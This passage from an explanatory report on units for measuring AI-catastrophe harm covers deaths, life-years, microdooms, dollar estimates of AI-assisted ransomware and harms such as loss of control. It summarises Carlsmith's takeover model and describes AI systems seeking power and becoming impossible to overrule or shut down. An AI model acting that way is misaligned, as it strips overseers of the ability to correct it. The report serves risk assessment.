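| Share of the world population killed | 0.00125% | 0.0005% | A |

Counting serious injuries along with deaths includes harm to survivors. The FAA does this in its launch limits, where "casualties" covers both. The simplest version gives a broken spine the same weight as a death, which few people would accept. British railway statistics have instead counted ten major injuries as one death. With that weighting, epidemic A scores 120,000 and epidemic B 41,000.

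Life-years lost are the years the victims would otherwise have lived. Disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs) also count the years that survivors spend in poor health, multiplied by a severity weight. In epidemic A, 200,000 survivors each spend 5 years in poor health with a severity weight of 0.2, which adds 200,000 × 5 × 0.2 = 200,000 DALYs to the million life-years lost.

People who prefer life-years argue that someone who dies at 25 loses far more than someone who dies at 80. The main objection is that both lose all the life they have left, and that a government shouldn't treat older citizens as worth less. DALYs are also controversial because they count a year lived with a disability as worth less than a year in full health. For AI catastrophes, the choice between deaths and life-years may matter less than in medicine. If a disaster killed people of all ages alike, victims would lose roughly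 40 years on average, and the two units would rank such disasters in the same order. Life-years add information only if a forecaster can predict the victims' ages.

A micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of death. Ronald Howard, a decision analyst at Stanford, introduced the unit so that people could compare small risks without long strings of zeros. Epidemic A would kill 100,000 of 8 billion people, or 12.5 per million. If it had a 1% chance of happening, the average person's risk would be 0.125 micromorts. Righetti's 12,000 additional expected deaths a year come to 1.5 micromorts per person, about the risk of riding a motorcycle for a few miles. That comparison helps an individual decide how much to worry, but it can make 12,000 deaths seem trivial.

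Some forecasters set the threshold for harm as a share of the world population. Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, for example, estimated the chance that at least 10% of humanity would die. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus suggests a lower threshold of 1%. He thinks extinction may be "vanishingly unlikely", because it would mean killing people everywhere on Earth, but that an incident killing at least 1% of the population is much more likely. One per cent of humanity is about 80 million people, close to the population of Germany.

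The share of humanity killed is useful for judging whether the survivors could keep hospitals, farms and governments running, but it is a poor measure of how bad the deaths are. In 1800, when about a billion people were alive, a million deaths would have been 0.1% of humanity, eight times the share they would be today, yet the victims would have lost just as much.

### Individual and societal risk

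A worldwide average doesn't show who faces the danger or whether the victims would die together. Many regulators therefore set separate limits on individual risk (the chance that a given person dies) and societal risk (the chance that a single event kills a group of people). Three dangers with the same expected deaths show why regulators need both limits.

| People exposed | Each person's yearly risk | Expected deaths a year | What usually happens |
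|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 workers, who die in separate accidents | 1% | 10 | About ten deaths every year |
| 10 million residents, who die in separate accidents | 1 in a million | 10 | About ten deaths every year |
| 10 million residents, who would all die in one disaster | 1 in a million | 10 | No deaths in almost every year |

Expected deaths are the number of people exposed multiplied by each person's risk, so a large risk to a few people can produce as many expected deaths as a small risk to many. Each worker is nevertheless in 10,000 times as much danger as each resident. It seems unfair to put so much risk on so few people, especially if others benefit. The main counterargument is that the workers may have accepted the danger in return for higher pay, while most residents never had a choice.

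According to Koessler and colleagues, many regulators limit individual risk to one death in a million people a year. Each resident's risk just meets that limit in both cases, including the one in which a single disaster would kill them all. For the whole world, the same limit would permit a one-in-a-million yearly chance of human extinction, or 8,000 expected deaths a year. Regulators would treat the single disaster differently only if they limited societal risk. A societal limit wouldn't protect the workers, though, because they die one at a time.

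Some people also need more protection than an average provides. American oil and gas facilities, for example, have to meet stricter limits where the people at risk are in schools, hospitals or prisons. A biological attack would probably be more dangerous for old people and people far from a good hospital.

### Why extinction may be worse than the number of deaths suggests

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before, and he asked readers which step is the bigger loss. With today's population, the first step is 7.92 billion deaths and the second is another 80 million, so by a count of deaths the first is 99 times as bad. On the logarithmic scale of an F/N curve, the two wars' death tolls would be at almost the same point.

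Parfit thought the second step was very much bigger than the first, though he expected most people to say the opposite. The Earth should remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. The survivors of the first war could eventually rebuild, but the second war would prevent almost all of the history that humanity might have had.

Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested a similar comparison in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). As Parfit had predicted, most people didn't find extinction uniquely bad. But most did when the researchers told them that humanity would have an extremely good future if it survived. People may therefore disagree with Parfit partly because they expect a worse future than he did.

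Nick Bostrom, also a philosopher, put numbers on the argument in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). If a billion people at a time could live on Earth for a billion years, and each lived for a century, there would be

10⁹ people × 10⁹ years ÷ 100 years per life = 10¹⁶ lives

Lowering the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save an expected 100 million lives. By this count, even a very small risk of extinction matters more than almost any disaster that leaves survivors able to rebuild. Bostrom considers this figure conservative because it leaves out the possibility that people settle other planets.

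One reply is the person-affecting view, on which an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. On this view, extinction doesn't harm future people who never come to exist. It would still be a terrible disaster because it would kill 8 billion people, but Parfit's second step, from 99% of people dead to everyone dead, would add only the last 80 million deaths and the loss of whatever else those people valued. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler has argued that this further loss could be large, since much of what people do, from cancer research to raising children, matters to them partly because they expect others to live after them.

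Parfit objected to the person-affecting view, which holds that an outcome can be bad only if it is worse for someone. Suppose a government chooses a policy that makes life miserable two centuries from now, and the policy also changes who meets whom, so that different people are born. The miserable people can't complain that the policy made them worse off, because without it they wouldn't have existed. The person-affecting view therefore implies that the government did nothing wrong to them, which most people find hard to believe. Defenders of the view have proposed several ways to avoid this conclusion, but philosophers disagree about whether any of them works.

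Another reply is that future lives count but there may not be so many of them. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. If the risk of extinction stayed that high in every century, humanity could expect to survive only five more full centuries on average. With about 10 billion lives in each, extinction now would prevent 50 billion future lives, which is 200,000 times fewer than Bostrom's figure. The philosopher David Thorstad has used calculations like this to argue that a high estimate of the danger can weaken the case for reducing it, because if humanity survives one danger, a later one will probably destroy it. Ord avoids this conclusion because he expects the risk to fall greatly if humanity gets through its present dangers.

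Anyone unsure which of them is right faces the problem of heavy tails again. A 1% chance that Bostrom's long future is possible contributes 100 trillion lives to the average, so the 50 billion barely affects it. The future might also contain more suffering than happiness, in which case more lives would not be better.

If the 80 million survivors of Parfit's first war had a one-in-ten chance of never recovering, the war's expected harm would also include a tenth of the loss he associates with extinction. A forecast that humanity would survive a disaster therefore isn't enough to determine how bad the disaster would be for the long-term future.

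### Microdooms

People who work on AI safety sometimes avoid these arguments by counting chances of catastrophe instead of deaths. A microdoom, named after the micromort, is a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe. The tournament's experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, or 30,000 microdooms, and the superforecasters put it at 0.38%, or 3,800. A safety project that cut the risk from 5% to 4.9% would avert 1,000 microdooms.

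Microdooms are convenient for comparing projects that aim to prevent the same catastrophe. Two people can agree that one project averts twice as many microdooms as another, even if only one of them thinks future generations count. But they will disagree about how a microdoom compares with other harms. If the catastrophe is extinction, one microdoom equals 8,000 expected deaths among people alive today, or 10 billion expected lives lost on Bostrom's figure for future lives.

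If everyone in the world took a separate one-in-a-million risk of death, such as a short motorcycle ride, about 8,000 people would die, and humanity would survive. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction has the same expected deaths, but only the extinction risk counts as a microdoom. The unit measures the danger that all the deaths happen together, which micromorts and expected deaths leave out. But the risk of a disaster that kills a billion people adds no microdooms unless that disaster makes a permanent collapse more likely.

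Microdooms also depend on what counts as doom. P(doom) is the usual shorthand for someone's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that some people use it to mean the chance of human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Loss of control might kill nobody. Two researchers who each claim to have averted 100 microdooms may therefore have reduced the chances of different events, and the figure of 8,000 expected deaths per microdoom applies only if doom means that everyone dies.

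### How people respond to the number of lives

Even people who think every life counts equally often don't judge numbers of lives that way. In the first of three experiments in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1996), 54 American students imagined running a small country and compared four aid programmes, two at a time. Two of the programmes would each save 4,500 Rwandan refugees from cholera, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000, but the students never saw these two as a pair. On a scale from −6 to +6, they gave the small-camp programme an average of 0.45 against the alternatives and the large-camp programme −0.20. When asked directly, 44% said it was better to save lives in the smaller camp, 42% had no preference and 14% preferred the larger one.

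In the second experiment, 162 students considered sending a water-purification plane that could keep about 1,500 people alive each day. They rated the benefit at 6.46 out of 8 for small camps and 4.54 for large ones, and would have sent the plane 93% of the time to the small camps but only 59% of the time to the large ones. These figures exclude the 17% of students who wrongly believed that the plane would save more people in a small camp. Practical worries, such as clean water causing a riot or failing to stop reinfection in a crowded camp, are an unlikely cause, because the students marked down large camps just as much when these already had nearly all the water they needed.

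The third experiment asked 165 students how many lives a treatment would have to save each year to deserve $10 million. About 65% wanted more lives saved when the disease was more common. Their median answers were 9,000 for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. Another 28% gave the same number for every disease, with a median of only 100. When the researchers then told the same students how many lives each treatment would save, more than 60% ranked the treatments by that number and only about 16% by the share of patients saved. Most students could therefore count every life equally when the question drew attention to the lives saved.

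Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues compare the effect with eyesight, because a candle makes more difference in a dark room than in a bright one. They cite an experiment on how people perceive the death tolls of wars, which fitted the formula

perceived size = k × (number of deaths)^0.32

where k is a constant. With that exponent, a war with ten times as many deaths seems only about twice as large, and one with a thousand times as many seems about nine times as large. (The paper says that nine times the deaths would seem three times as large, but that fits an exponent of 0.5.) When people saw the same tolls as deaths per day, the exponent rose to 0.99, so the perceived size grew almost in proportion to the deaths.

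Later studies report similar results. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* cites work by Bartels and by Jenni and Loewenstein in which people were less willing to help a fixed number of victims when more people needed help. It adds that compassion sometimes falls, rather than just levelling off, as the number of victims grows. Slovic (2024), in *Valuing life*, calls the result a "profound incoherence", because people strongly protect a single life in danger but protect it much less when it is one of many.

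Memory may be part of the reason. In an article for the British Academy, Christopher Olivola describes a model in which people judge a death toll by comparing it with others they have come across. Most fatal events kill few people, so a rise from 10 deaths to 100 moves the toll past those of many remembered events, while a rise from one million to ten million moves it past hardly any. The model also predicts that medium-sized disasters will seem more shocking in countries that rarely have them. Readers have little to compare a forecast of AI deaths with, because no one has lived through an AI catastrophe.

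The best-known experiment on insensitivity to scale was about birds rather than people. After the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, Exxon hired economists to examine surveys that ask what people would pay to protect nature, because it expected the government to use such a survey against it. Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues asked shoppers in two malls how much they would pay to stop waterbirds from dying in ponds of waste oil (*Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, 1992). Some read that this would save 2,000 birds, others 20,000 or 200,000. According to a foreword to the second edition, Exxon didn't influence the choice of topics or how the team worked.

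David Schkade and John Payne later used the same questionnaire with 87 people who thought aloud as they answered. The economist Richard Carson reanalysed both sets of data, and the table includes his figures for the second study.

| Birds saved | Share of the population, as the questionnaire gave it | Desvousges: average offer | Schkade and Payne: average offer | The same without the two highest offers |
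|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | "Much less than 1%" | $80 | $84 | $54 |
| 20,000 | "Less than 1%" | $78 | $62 | $62 |
| 200,000 | "About 2%" | $88 | $122 | $88 |

The median offer in the first study was $25 for all three numbers of birds, and the differences between the averages were small enough to be due to chance. Desvousges and colleagues concluded that the answers failed a basic test, since people should pay more to prevent more deaths.

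Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, blamed the survey rather than its respondents. He criticised the use of quick interviews in shopping malls, and pointed out that the questionnaire described the three numbers of birds as much less than 1%, less than 1% and about 2% of the population. Someone who noticed the percentages would have seen little difference between them. He also listed more than 30 other studies in which people offered to pay more for a larger amount of something, including one about preventing different numbers of deaths in car accidents. Carson had a stake in the dispute too, because he had led Alaska's survey-based valuation of the spill.

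His reanalysis shows that people responded to the number of birds, but only weakly. After he removed extreme answers from the first study, the predicted offer rose from about $47 for almost no birds to $64 for 2% of the population, an increase of about a third for a hundred times as many birds. People could reasonably offer less than a hundred times as much, since their budgets are limited and the first birds saved may matter most to them. Economists have continued to argue about how large a response is enough. *On the adequacy of scope test results* (Chapman, Bishop and colleagues, 2016) discusses this question, and Whitehead (2024) replied to Desvousges and his co-authors in a related dispute.

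For readers of AI forecasts, the experiments about human lives matter more than those about birds. A 10% chance of a million deaths and a 10% chance of ten million may feel almost the same, although the second means ten times as many expected deaths. Writers can help by putting the two figures side by side, and by stating both how many people are in danger and how many lives a precaution would save. For a long disaster such as an epidemic, they could also give a daily rate. A million deaths in a year is about 2,700 a day, and ten million is about 27,000. Describing a million deaths as "about 0.01% of humanity" could have the opposite effect, for the reason Carson gave about the birds.

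People who set risk limits shouldn't rely on how serious each death toll feels. In a talk reported by The Psychologist, Slovic described two defensible standards. One values every life equally, and the other counts very large losses for more because they threaten the survival of a whole group. The first corresponds to a neutral limit line on an F/N curve and the second to a steeper one. If a regulator instead followed the perceived size of the death tolls in the war experiment, it would require a disaster ten times as deadly to be only about twice as rare, and so would accept nearly five times as many expected deaths from it as from the smaller disaster.

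## Counting harm in money

A cyberattack can shut factories and empty bank accounts without killing anyone, so counting only deaths would put its harm at zero. Measuring harm in money includes these losses, and it can combine a few large ones with thousands of small ones. But "$100 million of damage" can mean several different things.

### What a damage figure includes

Suppose ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, stops production at a car-parts maker for two weeks. The company pays a $2 million ransom and spends $5 million investigating the attack and repairing its computers. It loses $20 million of output, after subtracting the cost of the materials it didn't use. Carmakers that needed its parts lose another $30 million, while rival suppliers gain $15 million of business. The company then spends $3 million on better defences. Its insurer pays out $12 million,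 and its shares lose $60 million in value.

| What the figure counts | Sum ($ million) | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Direct loss (money stolen or extorted) | 2 | $2 million |
| Direct loss, repair and new defences | 2 + 5 + 3 | $10 million |
| Insured loss | 12 | $12 million |
| The company's loss from the attack | 2 + 5 + 20 | $27 million |
| Repair and lost output across the economy | 5 + 20 + 30 − 15 | $40 million |
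| Fall in the company's market value | 60 | $60 million |

These totals overlap, so adding them would count some losses twice. Shares fall because investors expect lower profits, so the $60 million fall in share value already reflects much of the company's $27 million loss. The insurance payment only moves part of that loss to the insurer. Figures for insured losses are relatively reliable because insurers check claims. However, many small businesses have no cover and many policies exclude attacks by states, so the insured total may leave out the worst attacks.

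*Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), surveys 27 estimates. It focuses on direct losses, the cost of responding to attacks and spending on defence, as in the table's second row. Including defence spending captures more of what crime costs society, but a year of heavy spending and no successful attacks would still show damage. GovAI notes that cybersecurity vendors may have a commercial incentive to inflate their estimates.

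### A model of AI-assisted ransomware

In December 2025 a team led by SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, published nine models of how AI might increase the damage from cyberattacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, measured all the harm in US dollars for simplicity, although they acknowledge that attacks can also cause psychological harm and deaths. Each model uses the same formula:

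expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The most detailed example is about ten-person gangs that attack businesses with 75 to 250 employees. The gangs break in through flaws in internet-facing software, steal data, encrypt the victim's files and demand a ransom. In the baseline, the gangs get no useful help from AI.

Murray and colleagues estimate the number of gangs by starting with about 700 "affiliates", criminals who use ransomware supplied by larger groups and share the proceeds. They assume that 200 of these are ten-person gangs, that 40% of those gangs target businesses of this size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those get in through software flaws. That leaves about nine gangs, which they round to 10.

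Three methods gave different estimates of the number of attempts a year: 150 from the working time of a ten-person gang, 350 from past successes, and 400 from the income needed to keep a gang motivated. The chosen estimate, 200, gives most weight to working time.

An attempt succeeds only if the gang completes every step. After two preparatory steps that the model treats as certain, the gang has to break in, run its code, gain administrator rights, explore the network, spread to other machines, collect data, stay in contact with its software, send the data out and encrypt the files. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded:

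0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 ≈ 6.4%

Raising every step by only five percentage points would nearly double the result, to 11.7%.

Murray and colleagues estimate that each successful attack causes $650,000 in recovery costs, including downtime and lost opportunities, plus an average of $165,000 in ransom. The ransom figure assumes that 30% of victims pay a mean of $550,000. They didn't have that mean for the latest year, so they multiplied a survey's typical payment of $106,000 by about five, the ratio of the mean ransom demand to the median in an earlier survey. A few very large ransoms therefore strongly affect the estimate.

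Multiplying the four parts gives

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $815,000 ≈ $104 million a year

The published figure is $102 million because the paper rounds the damage to $0.8 million.

Readers can use the formula to find out which assumption matters. It implies about 13 successful attacks per gang each year, but one of the paper's sources suggests only about three victims a year for each affiliate of LockBit, a large ransomware operation. Murray and colleagues treat that as evidence about individual criminals, but elsewhere they define an affiliate as a whole gang. Three successes per gang would reduce the baseline to about $24 million. LockBit's affiliates probably included both individuals and gangs, so the right number of successes per gang could be between three and 13.

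### Human and simulated experts

Murray and colleagues next estimated how AI would change each part of the formula. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They asked the nine to suppose that attackers had an AI system able to solve test problems up to a certain difficulty. The problems came from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws. For each part and each level of difficulty, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. They then discussed their answers in a workshop run by superforecasters and made a second set of estimates.

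The small-business ransomware model alone required 50 estimates from each expert in each round, so the team used human experts only for that model. For the other eight, it used Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic language model, to simulate five experts, including a malware analyst and a specialist in network defence. One human expert checked the simulated answers for implausible values. The team also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware model to compare their estimates with those of the human experts.

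A computer then drew 100,000 sets of values from the experts' ranges and multiplied the values in each set. The paper gives full dollar results for the simulated experts. The first five rows of the table use single most likely values, and the fifth is the product of the four above it. The last two rows show the published totals.

| | No useful AI | Best AI of late 2025 | AI that solves all the test problems |
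|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Damage per success | $0.82 million | $0.91 million | $0.95 million |
| Product of these values | $104 million | $258 million | $590 million |
| Published most likely total | $102 million | $103 million | $196 million |
| Published 90% range | Not given | $9 million–$1.7 billion | $30 million–$2.9 billion |

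Murray and colleagues calculated the published totals in two different ways. The baseline is a product of best guesses, while the totals with AI are the most common results of a simulation. When the ranges are wide and lopsided, the most common product can be much smaller than the product of the most common values, so the published totals show almost no increase with the AI of late 2025. Multiplying best guesses in all three columns gives a fairer comparison, and the damage then rises about 2.5 times with the AI of late 2025 and nearly six times with the stronger system.

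"Expected damage" means the mean, which neither method gives. If the simulated totals are roughly lognormal, their ranges imply means of about $450 million and $780 million. These are well above the published most likely totals because the distributions have heavy tails.

The human experts expected AI to increase the damage much more than the simulated experts did, in some cases by over ten times as much. The simulated answers were within 6% of the human answers on average for probabilities, but up to 70% lower for quantities such as the number of gangs. Because the estimates are multiplied together, if those for gangs, attempts and damage were all 70% too low, the total would be only 2.7% of what it should be.

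*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes some recent work with simulated experts as promising because their estimates correlated closely with human ones. Correlation is useful for ranking risks, but it doesn't show that the dollar totals are right, since estimates that are always 70% too low can correlate perfectly with the true values. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which evaluates simulated panels, cites an earlier study that found only a moderate correlation with people's ratings. Human estimates can also be flawed, and one of the nine experts gave an AI-assisted value three times lower than the baseline, apparently by overlooking the baseline.

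Oddly, the simulated experts' estimates implied that the AI of late 2025 reduced the expected damage in two of the nine models, those for espionage by states and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. They also gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, which removed some of the very high values and lowered the mean even where their best guess had hardly changed.

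### What the authors think the models can't do

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. Criminals rarely publish their failures and victims often hide attacks, so even the baseline depends on sparse data. The researchers assume that attackers can get around an AI system's safeguards and that defenders don't improve their own methods. If companies used AI to find and repair flaws first, damage could be much lower. A company deciding whether to release a model would also want to know the worldwide total, but the nine scenarios are too narrow to add up to one.

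They suspect that experts find it hard to allow for extreme losses when giving a best guess and a range, and suggest that decision-makers may prefer the chance of exceeding a stated amount. GovAI used both forms in *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms*, a study of programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves. It ran a pilot survey in 2025, before Anthropic released Claude Mythos. Respondents considered what would happen if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers write elite-level exploits. Under that assumption, their median estimate of the chance of at least one worm attack costing $10 billion or more in 2026 roughly tripled, and their median estimate of total expected damage rose between two and five times, to tens of billions of dollars a year. The sample was small, and the figures depend on an ability that AI might not have had in 2026.

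### Carlsmith's trillion dollars

Money can also show how large an event is without putting a value on it. One of the six steps in Joe Carlsmith's model of an AI takeover is that some AI systems seek power in "high-impact" ways. He suggests more than $1 trillion of damage as an example, about eight times the damage from Hurricane Katrina in 2005. This rules out minor incidents, such as an AI agent deleting a company's database.

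Multiplying Carlsmith's first four probabilities gives the chance of reaching that point by 2070:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 ≈ 14%

The last two steps, from $1 trillion in harm to an existential catastrophe, reduce the figure from 14% to 5%. In his model, more than a third of the events that pass the trillion-dollar mark therefore end in existential catastrophe. Multiplying 14% by $1 trillion gives $140 billion, but this is a poor estimate of the expected harm because it values the permanent loss of human control at the same $1 trillion as an event from which people recover.

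Whether an event crosses the threshold also depends on what counts as damage. AI systems might take control of a government without destroying anything that has a price, or steal $1 trillion of assets and leave them intact. Falling share prices are also a poor measure of damage. In January 2025, the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in one day after a cheap AI model from the Chinese company DeepSeek alarmed investors, although no factory or computer had been damaged. A threshold for 2070 should also specify the year of its prices, since with 2% annual inflation, $1 trillion in 2021 would be equivalent to about $2.6 trillion in 2070.

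### Rich and poor victims

A simple total treats every dollar as equally important, although losing $1,000 might leave a poor family without food and hardly affect a rich one. Economists can correct for this with distributional weights, which count a poor person's dollar for more:

weight = (average income ÷ victim's income)^η

The exponent η describes how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If η is 0, all dollars count equally. If it is 1, a dollar matters twice as much to someone with half the income. The British Treasury's guidance on public spending uses 1.3.

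Suppose one AI-assisted scam takes $1,000 from each of 10,000 people who earn $10,000 a year, and another takes $2,000 from each of 10,000 people who earn $100,000. The average income is $50,000.

| | Scam on poor victims | Scam on rich victims |
|---|---|---|
| Simple total | $10 million | $20 million |
| Weighted total, η = 1 | $50 million | $10 million |
| Weighted total, η = 1.3 | $81 million | $8 million |

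Weighting reverses the ranking, but the size of the difference depends on η, whose value is partly a moral choice. Weighting also requires knowing the victims' incomes. When a company loses money, its owners, workers and customers may all bear part of the loss, and a forecaster can rarely tell how much each group bears. Publishing the simple total alongside the weighted one lets readers see the effect of the weights.

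A forecast can identify which groups are likely to lose the money, even if it doesn't include their incomes. In *Who Pays?*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American research institute, argues that small businesses in the United States may suffer most from AI-powered attacks. They may lack access to the best AI models for defence, or be unable to afford the staff and computing to use them. An $815,000 attack would cost 8% of annual revenue for a company with $10 million in sales, but less than 0.1% for one with $1 billion.

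### Theft and other transfers

When a gang collects a ransom, the victim loses money and the gang gains it. An economist who counts everyone's wealth equally would therefore leave the ransom out of society's losses. Recovery costs would still count, because recovery uses up work and equipment that people could have used for something else.

Excluding ransoms lowers the ransomware model's baseline by only about a fifth, from $104 million to $83 million. The paper lists ransom and recovery separately, so readers can make the adjustment themselves. Excluding transfers matters much more for frauds such as redirecting an invoice payment, where nearly all of the loss may be a transfer.

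There are also good reasons to count stolen money. Most people don't think a criminal's gain makes up for the victim's loss, and a court wouldn't reduce a thief's liability because the thief enjoyed the money. Theft also wastes resources that the simple sum leaves out. One source that Murray and colleagues cite puts the running costs of some ransomware groups at $100,000 a month or more. A gang in their model collects about $2.1 million a year, so such costs would use up more than half of that. Where the money pays skilled people who could have done useful work, society loses what they would have produced. Potential victims spend money on locks, guards and software they wouldn't otherwise need.

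### Damage set against benefits

AI also produces economic gains, so counting only its damage can seem one-sided. If AI added $100 billion to a country's output and caused $10 billion of damage through cybercrime, the gross harm would be $10 billion and the net effect would be a gain of $90 billion.

The net figure is useful if the country can only accept or reject the technology as it is. It is misleading when a safeguard could prevent much of the harm and keep most of the benefit. For example, a safeguard that prevented $6 billion of the cybercrime and reduced the gains by $1 billion would leave the country $5 billion better off, even though AI was already beneficial overall. The people who gain from AI may also be different from those who lose, and the winners may not compensate the losers.

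Counting harm and benefit separately avoids both problems. A decision-maker can still subtract one from the other, but can't recover the two figures from a net total. Separate figures also make it possible to set a limit on harm, because a company couldn't offset $10 billion of damage with its customers' higher profits. Some benefits still belong in the harm figure. If AI helps companies repair flaws before criminals find them, it prevents some of the same attacks that it makes easier elsewhere. The SaferAI models leave out such defences, which would overstate the increase in cybercrime.

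### Why institutions still use money

Insurers need a dollar figure because they collect premiums and pay claims in money. A 2% yearly chance of a $5 million claim costs an insurer $100,000 a year on average, so it has to charge more than that to cover its expenses and the risk of an unusually bad year. The policy also needs a maximum payout, which limits the insurer's losses from rare but extreme harms.

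Courts usually can't undo the harm, but they can order the person responsible to pay for it. A judge has to decide which losses the attack caused and whether they were too remote, so the carmakers' $30 million loss might be real but not recoverable in court. Courts also award money for pain and injury, which have no market price, and they set the amount using legal rules and earlier cases.

Regulators measure harm in money partly because the cost of complying with a rule is already in dollars, so they can compare it directly with the damage the rule prevents. Murray and colleagues also think people will agree more easily on limits to expected harm than on limits to what an AI system can do.

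Counting harm in money works best where an attack has identifiable victims and financial losses that can be added up. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) hope to extend their method to biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI, using other units of harm where these fit better. They don't claim that it works for effects that build up gradually across society, such as disruption of the labour market.

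## Harms that neither deaths nor dollars measure

A government that used AI to stay in power permanently might kill few people and run a growing economy. A count of deaths or money lost would then show little harm, although most people would consider the outcome terrible. The same measures would understate several other harms that people fear from AI.

### Six harms without a natural unit

Suppose AI systems gradually take over running companies, armies and ministries, until people can no longer overrule them or switch them off. Nobody need die, and output might rise, but people would have lost the ability to correct mistakes or choose a different future. If that loss were permanent, it would be an existential catastrophe. Christiano's estimates imply that most people survive in half of AI takeovers, so a forecast of mass death leaves out much of the danger he sees. Loss of control is also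 hard to recognise. Until people try to refuse an AI system's advice, those who follow it because it is good look much like those who can't refuse it.

Authoritarian lock-in is a dictatorship that nobody can remove. Past dictators needed soldiers, police and officials, who might refuse orders. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* cites an argument that AI could weaken this check by replacing the human labour and consent that states depend on. A death toll can be misleading here. If a regime kills 1,000 opponents in its first year and nobody in its tenth, it may have become gentler, or people may have stopped resisting. Multiplying the number of people under the regime by the number of years gives a rough measure of the harm (50 million people for a century is 5 billion person-years), but nobody can forecast how long a regime will last if it might never end.

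Democratic institutions can also weaken in small steps, without any takeover. The cost of repeating an election is easy to calculate but a poor measure of the harm if voters get a government they didn't choose or stop believing any result. AI's contribution to the harm is also hard to estimate, because forged videos are only one influence on a close vote.

After a leak of hospital records, investigators can add up the money that patients lose to fraud, but that total leaves out the harm to a patient whose employer learns about her illness. A surveillance system that never leaks causes no fraud losses, even if it makes people afraid to attend a protest. Counting the people affected is easy, but leaking a million email addresses may do less harm than leaking a thousand psychiatric files.

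Discrimination can do harm without changing total deaths or total income. Suppose 5,000 men and 5,000 women, all equally qualified, apply for 1,000 jobs with the same pay, and a biased AI system picks 600 men and 400 women. Total wages are the same as if it had picked 500 of each, because 100 men gain the wages that 100 women lose. Counting those 100 jobs captures part of the harm but leaves out the insult of unequal treatment. If many employers buy the same system, it may also shut the same people out of jobs at all of them.

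Harm to AI systems is the hardest to measure, because nobody knows whether they have feelings. If they do, a death toll would depend on whether deleting one of a thousand identical copies counts as a death. A dollar figure would measure only the owner's loss, so an AI system that suffered while earning its owner money would appear as a gain.

### Forecasting an event instead

When a harm has no unit of measurement, people can sometimes forecast an observable event that would make it more likely, such as the theft of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model without the developer's safeguards. A theft either happens or doesn't, so organisers can score forecasts of it. The authorities may also be able to respond before the thieves do any damage.

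Someone still has to estimate how much a theft would raise the risk of harm. Suppose a theft has a 5% chance of happening, and the chance of authoritarian lock-in is 2% with a theft and 0.5% without one. The total risk is then 0.1% + 0.475%, or about 0.58%, and preventing every theft would lower it only to 0.5%. In this example, most of the danger comes from people who don't need to steal the model, such as a government with lawful access or the developer's own executives. A company that tracked only thefts would miss this danger. It might also fail to notice a theft, or count the theft of an obsolete model that could do little damage.

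Other harms have possible stand-ins too, each with its own gap.

| Harm | Event to forecast | What the event leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | An AI system runs for 30 days on computers that its developer can't shut down | Gradual dependence on systems that nobody dares to switch off |
| Authoritarian lock-in | A government cancels a national election | Rigged elections that take place on time |
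| Erosion of democracy | A court annuls an election because of AI forgeries | Voters who no longer believe any news |
| Loss of privacy | Records of more than a million people leak | Lawful mass surveillance |
| Discrimination | A court finds an AI hiring tool biased | Bias that no applicant can prove |
| Harm to AI systems | None that people agree on | All of it |

An event counted as a harm can also be a sign that institutions are working. In December 2024 Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence reports of a covert online campaign. Someone counting annulled elections would record this as damage to democracy, but supporters of the ruling saw it as defending democracy.

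### Describing severity in words

A scale of severity levels can include harms that aren't measured in numbers. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, for each of ten areas of harm. MIT FutureTech, a research group involved in the study, has published the full descriptions of the levels. The table gives shortened descriptions of the top three levels for five of the areas. The other five areas are damage to infrastructure, damage to property, damage to the environment, toxic or malicious content, and human and civil rights.

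| Area | 3: Substantial | 4: Severe | 5: Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 1–99 casualties | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence |
| Financial loss | $1 million–$100 million | $100 million–$10 billion | $100 billion to more than $10 trillion |
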